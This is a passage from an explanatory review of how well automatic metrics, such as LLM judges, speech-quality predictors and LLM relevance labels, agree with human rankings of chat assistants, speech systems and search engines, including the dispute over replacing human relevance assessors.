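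The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B when asked to choose labels, reached a τ of 0.83, meaning it put about 91% of pairs in the same order as voters did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The wording of the task mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, and asking for a score or a label usually worked better than asking for a comparison. The voters used different prompts from the judges, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

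Gera and colleagues identified two traits that a ranking correlation does not show. They call the first decisiveness. When voters preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. A more decisive judge needs fewer items to tell two systems apart. For example, if a judge turned a 56% preference into a 65% one, Lee's formula would require 117 verdicts instead of 731. Part of the gap between judges and voters arises because voters' tastes differ, which pulls their win rates towards 50%, but judges may also be recognising strong systems by superficial features.

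The second trait is bias towards particular systems, measured after correcting for decisiveness. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Ranking accuracy, measured by τ, fell with bias (a correlation of −0.56) and rose with decisiveness (0.55). The two traits were almost unrelated, so a decisive judge can still be biased.

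### Assistants of similar quality

Two later studies looked at close pairs. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 systems with 12 judges and recalculated τ for pairs that were close on Chatbot Arena. They kept only pairs whose human confidence intervals did not overlap, so that noise in the votes could not explain much of the disagreement. Agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o and the AlpacaEval prompts, τ fell by 0.25 for pairs within about 40 rating points, equivalent to 12.5 percentage points of pairwise accuracy. The closest groups were small, since 5% of the 153 possible pairs is about eight.

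Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, selected pairs of systems by the difference in benchmark scores, as Deutsch and colleagues did for summaries. The table gives their τ and, in brackets, the equivalent pairwise accuracy, ignoring ties.

| Pairs included | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 (93%) | 0.77 (89%) |
| Less than 10 points apart | 0.73 (87%) | 0.47 (74%) |
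| Less than 5 points apart | 0.52 (76%) | 0.33 (66%) |
| Less than 2 points apart | 0.20 (60%) | 0.21 (60%) |

Recent papers typically reported gains of about 2 points on these benchmarks. A gain that small predicts which system voters would prefer little better than guessing does.

Part of the problem may be that every model is compared with the same reference model. If model A beats the reference on 96% of prompts and model B beats it on 95%, then under the Bradley–Terry model A would beat B 56% of the time. With 500 prompts, the 1-point difference in their scores is only about 0.8 standard errors, but A's lead in a direct comparison would be about 2.6 standard errors. A once-strong reference therefore becomes less useful as the tested models improve.

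Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in human votes. They took 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes and ranked models using only the votes that involved one fixed reference model. For each of the ten references they tried, the correlation with the official ranking was below 0.6. Using fewer votes also adds noise, so the fixed reference may not fully explain the low correlation. The best references were generally similar in ability to the models under test.

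### Results from newer judges

Current judges still differ widely in how well they rank systems. In Han and Kim's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close to the voters' ranking of nine systems, while GPT-6 Luna did not. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell in between, each with 6 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Both ranked Claude Opus 4, an older model, fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Self-preference cannot explain every error of this kind, because Luna, an OpenAI model, overrated Anthropic's systems more than any other judge did.

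Teams without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this safeguard on the 23 pairs for which voters had a significant preference.

| Judges | Significant verdicts | Verdicts that matched voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

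Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 pairs undecided. Requiring agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite removed no errors, because both were wrong about the same pair. Without human votes, a team could not tell whether two judges made the same errors. A majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

Agreement between model judges is also weak evidence of how an individual person voted. Han and Kim cite an analysis that Arena published in September 2026, in which twelve models judged 1,460 recent comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Individual votes are noisy, so the judges were not necessarily wrong when the voter disagreed.

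Human labels can reduce bias in the win rates that LLM judges produce. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges on Chatbot Arena data. All three gave biased win rates, which could change the ranking of the models being compared. Using a tenth of the human votes to estimate each judge's error rates brought the bias close to zero.

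Arena now has its own automatic metric, AutoEval, which is a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. It predicts voters' preferences 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. Arena uses it to supplement human evaluation where voting cannot scale quickly enough. AutoEval may be less accurate when a new model writes in a style that was rare in the training votes.

An LLM judge that predicts Chatbot Arena results may fail on another task. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared LLM judges with human panels on marketing ideas. The Spearman correlation between their rankings of models was typically 0.35 or lower, and the order often differed between LLM judges. A team that screened marketing assistants this way could reject good candidates even when the models differed considerably in quality.

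### Synthetic speech

Researchers usually evaluate synthetic speech by its mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. The automatic metric is a neural network that takes a recording and predicts this score. In the VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition for such networks, teams submit predictions for recordings whose human ratings they cannot see.

*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a track that tested how well predictors rank systems of higher quality than any they have encountered. It used BVCC, a collection of rated speech from 187 systems. Earlier researchers had run separate new listening tests on roughly the best 50%, 25%, 12% and 6% of these systems (about 94, 47, 22 and 11). Teams received no official training data for these narrower tests. According to a paper on one of the entries, *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024), teams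 could check their predictors on ratings from the 50% group, and the organisers scored them on the 25% and 12% groups.

Several teams beat the organisers' baseline. But *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), a review of these competitions, reports that the predictions were significantly less accurate than the ratings the same systems had received in the full test. On another track, which covered synthetic singing and was not limited to the best systems, every entry had a system-level Spearman correlation above 0.8.

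The comparison with the original ratings shows that the order of the best systems is at least partly repeatable. If the differences among them were only noise, ratings from the first test could not have predicted those from the second. The comparison also tends to understate how reliable the original ratings are, because selecting systems with high ratings favours those that were lucky in the first test, and that luck does not carry over.

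### How the range of quality affects listeners

New listening tests were necessary because listeners' ratings of a system depend on which other systems are in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied listeners' tendency to use the whole rating scale whatever range of quality a test contains. Listeners may give all the good systems a 4 or a 5 when the test also includes very poor ones, but they start giving some good systems a 2 or a 3 when the test includes no poor ones.

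Suppose two systems score 4.3 and 4.1 in a test of systems that vary widely in quality, but 3.9 and 3.4 in a test of leading systems only. If single ratings are equally noisy in both tests, listeners need to rate only about a sixth as many recordings to detect the 0.5-point gap as the 0.2-point gap, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The second stage of the two-stage rule could therefore need fewer recordings, as long as listeners hear the finalists in a separate test.

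The drawback is that scores from different tests are not comparable. In the example, the better system scored 3.9 in the narrow test, while the worse system scored 4.1 in the wide one. A company therefore cannot compare a new system's MOS with one from an old paper. If it tests finalists separately, it also cannot put their scores in the same table as those of the systems it dropped.

Stretching the scale does not by itself change the order of the systems. A network trained on ratings from wide tests may predict scores near 4.2 for every leading system. Its error on the narrow test would then be large, but it could still rank the systems perfectly. The challenge's rank correlations are therefore more relevant to choosing a system than its mean squared error.

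### Relevance labels in search

Researchers test search engines with a set of queries, a collection of documents and labels that record how relevant each document is to each query. A run is the list of documents that one system returns for every query. A common score for runs is nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. If rel_i is the relevance label of the document in position i, then

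DCG = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1)

and nDCG is this sum divided by the highest value that any ordering could achieve. Suppose that only the first and fourth documents are relevant, with labels of 1. DCG is 1 + 0.43, the best possible value is 1 + 0.63, and nDCG is 0.88.

The expensive part of nDCG is the human labels. Replacing them with a language model's labels leaves the formula unchanged and makes nDCG an automatic metric in the same sense as an LLM judge's score. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source tool for this, based on a method developed at Microsoft's search engine Bing. On five years of data from TREC, NIST's series of search evaluations, system rankings based on the tool's labels correlated highly with those based on human labels.

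*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay and Craswell, 2024) reports a larger test at TREC 2024, with 77 runs from 19 teams. NIST's assessors labelled documents in the usual way, and the organisers also tried three procedures that relied on UMBRELA to different degrees. Fully automatic labels again produced rankings that correlated highly with the human ones, both for nDCG and for the share of relevant documents that a run found. Labels that people produced with the model's help did not bring the rankings closer to the fully human ones.

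Human assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. If the model had also marked the second document in the example as relevant, nDCG would have risen from 0.88 to 0.97. Such an increase does no harm if it is about the same for every run, but it changes the ranking if the model mainly overrates the kind of document that some systems return more often. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that a high correlation between system rankings can hide disagreement on the labels.

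### The dispute over replacing human assessors

In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject the conclusion that these results imply. They point out that other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence almost two years earlier, and that nobody had since answered those researchers' concerns.

One of their objections is that a high τ can hide errors among the best runs. The 77 runs form 2,926 pairs, but only 45 of these are between runs in the top ten. A τ of 0.9 would leave about 146 pairs in the wrong order, which could include all 45. Errors among the best runs matter because researchers reuse TREC's labels for years to test new systems, which they usually compare with the best existing ones. Runs from the same team also tend to be similar, so 77 runs from 19 teams provide less evidence than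 77 independent systems would.

The other objection is that the evaluation can be circular, because a search engine can use a language model to decide which documents to return, and the evaluator can then use a similar model to decide which documents are relevant. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates the problem with BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by matching keywords. If an evaluator defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine. To show the problem in practice, Clarke and Dietz entered a run at TREC 2024 that they had designed to exploit automatic labels.

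*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems that used language models with "oracle" rankers, which start from an ideal ordering based on human labels and then get worse by controlled amounts. A selected group of oracle rankers all scored above every LLM-based system under human labels, but below every one of them under the LLM judges' labels. The size of this reversal calls for some caution, because the oracle rankers have a built-in advantage when the same human labels decide the score.

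Defenders of automatic labels can reply that using a judge's signal inside a search engine often improves results for people too, so a high score may be partly deserved. They can also cite Upadhyay and Craswell's finding that adding human effort brought no clear benefit, though that finding is based on correlation over all the runs, a measure Clarke and Dietz consider inadequate. Hiding the labels or using several judges does not remove the circularity, since a developer can build a similar panel of judges into a search engine.

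### Why agreement falls in each field

The pattern from translation appears most clearly in chat assistants, and Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of its cause. The test assumes that a benchmark's errors are normally distributed with the same typical size for every pair of assistants, and that score differences are evenly spread between 0 and 10 points. Fitting the error size to the pairs less than 10 points apart then gives predictions for the closer pairs.

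| Pairs included | AlpacaEval: predicted | AlpacaEval: actual | Arena-Hard: predicted | Arena-Hard: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points apart | 75% | 76% | 63% | 66% |
| Less than 2 points apart | 61% | 60% | 55% | 60% |

Neither benchmark does clearly worse on close pairs than a constant error would predict. The gaps between systems shrink while the error stays the same, as with COMET and BLEU in Microsoft's translation data. Some of that error is noise in the votes, but Gao, Liu and colleagues found a sharp fall even among pairs that voters could separate, so much of the error probably comes from the judges.

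For speech, the main cause was probably that the predictors' errors were too large for such small differences in quality. The number of systems seems less important, because the groups of about 47 and 22 systems were much larger than the groups of four that made some translation results erratic. Inconsistency among listeners also seems less important, because the older ratings showed that their preferences among the best systems were partly repeatable. The predictors had also learned from ratings of generally poorer speech, so their errors may be larger on the best systems, but the competition's results cannot separate this effect from that of the smaller differences in quality.

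Search fits the pattern less well. The reversal between oracle and LLM-based rankers depended on how developers had built the systems. It resembles Shy-hunyuan-MT's false lead in translation more than an error in ranking two close systems. Human evaluation limited to systems with similar scores would not catch it, because the biased labels can make the gap look large.

Luna's results and the marketing study are more serious exceptions, because the judges in both did badly across the whole range of systems. Luna was wrong about half of the clear pairs on which its verdict was significant. The fault was Luna's, since Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the voters almost perfectly on the same pairs. In the marketing study, the human panels may be partly responsible, since people can reasonably disagree about which idea is more creative. A team in a new field therefore has to check its metric against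 some human judgements before using even the first stage of the rule.
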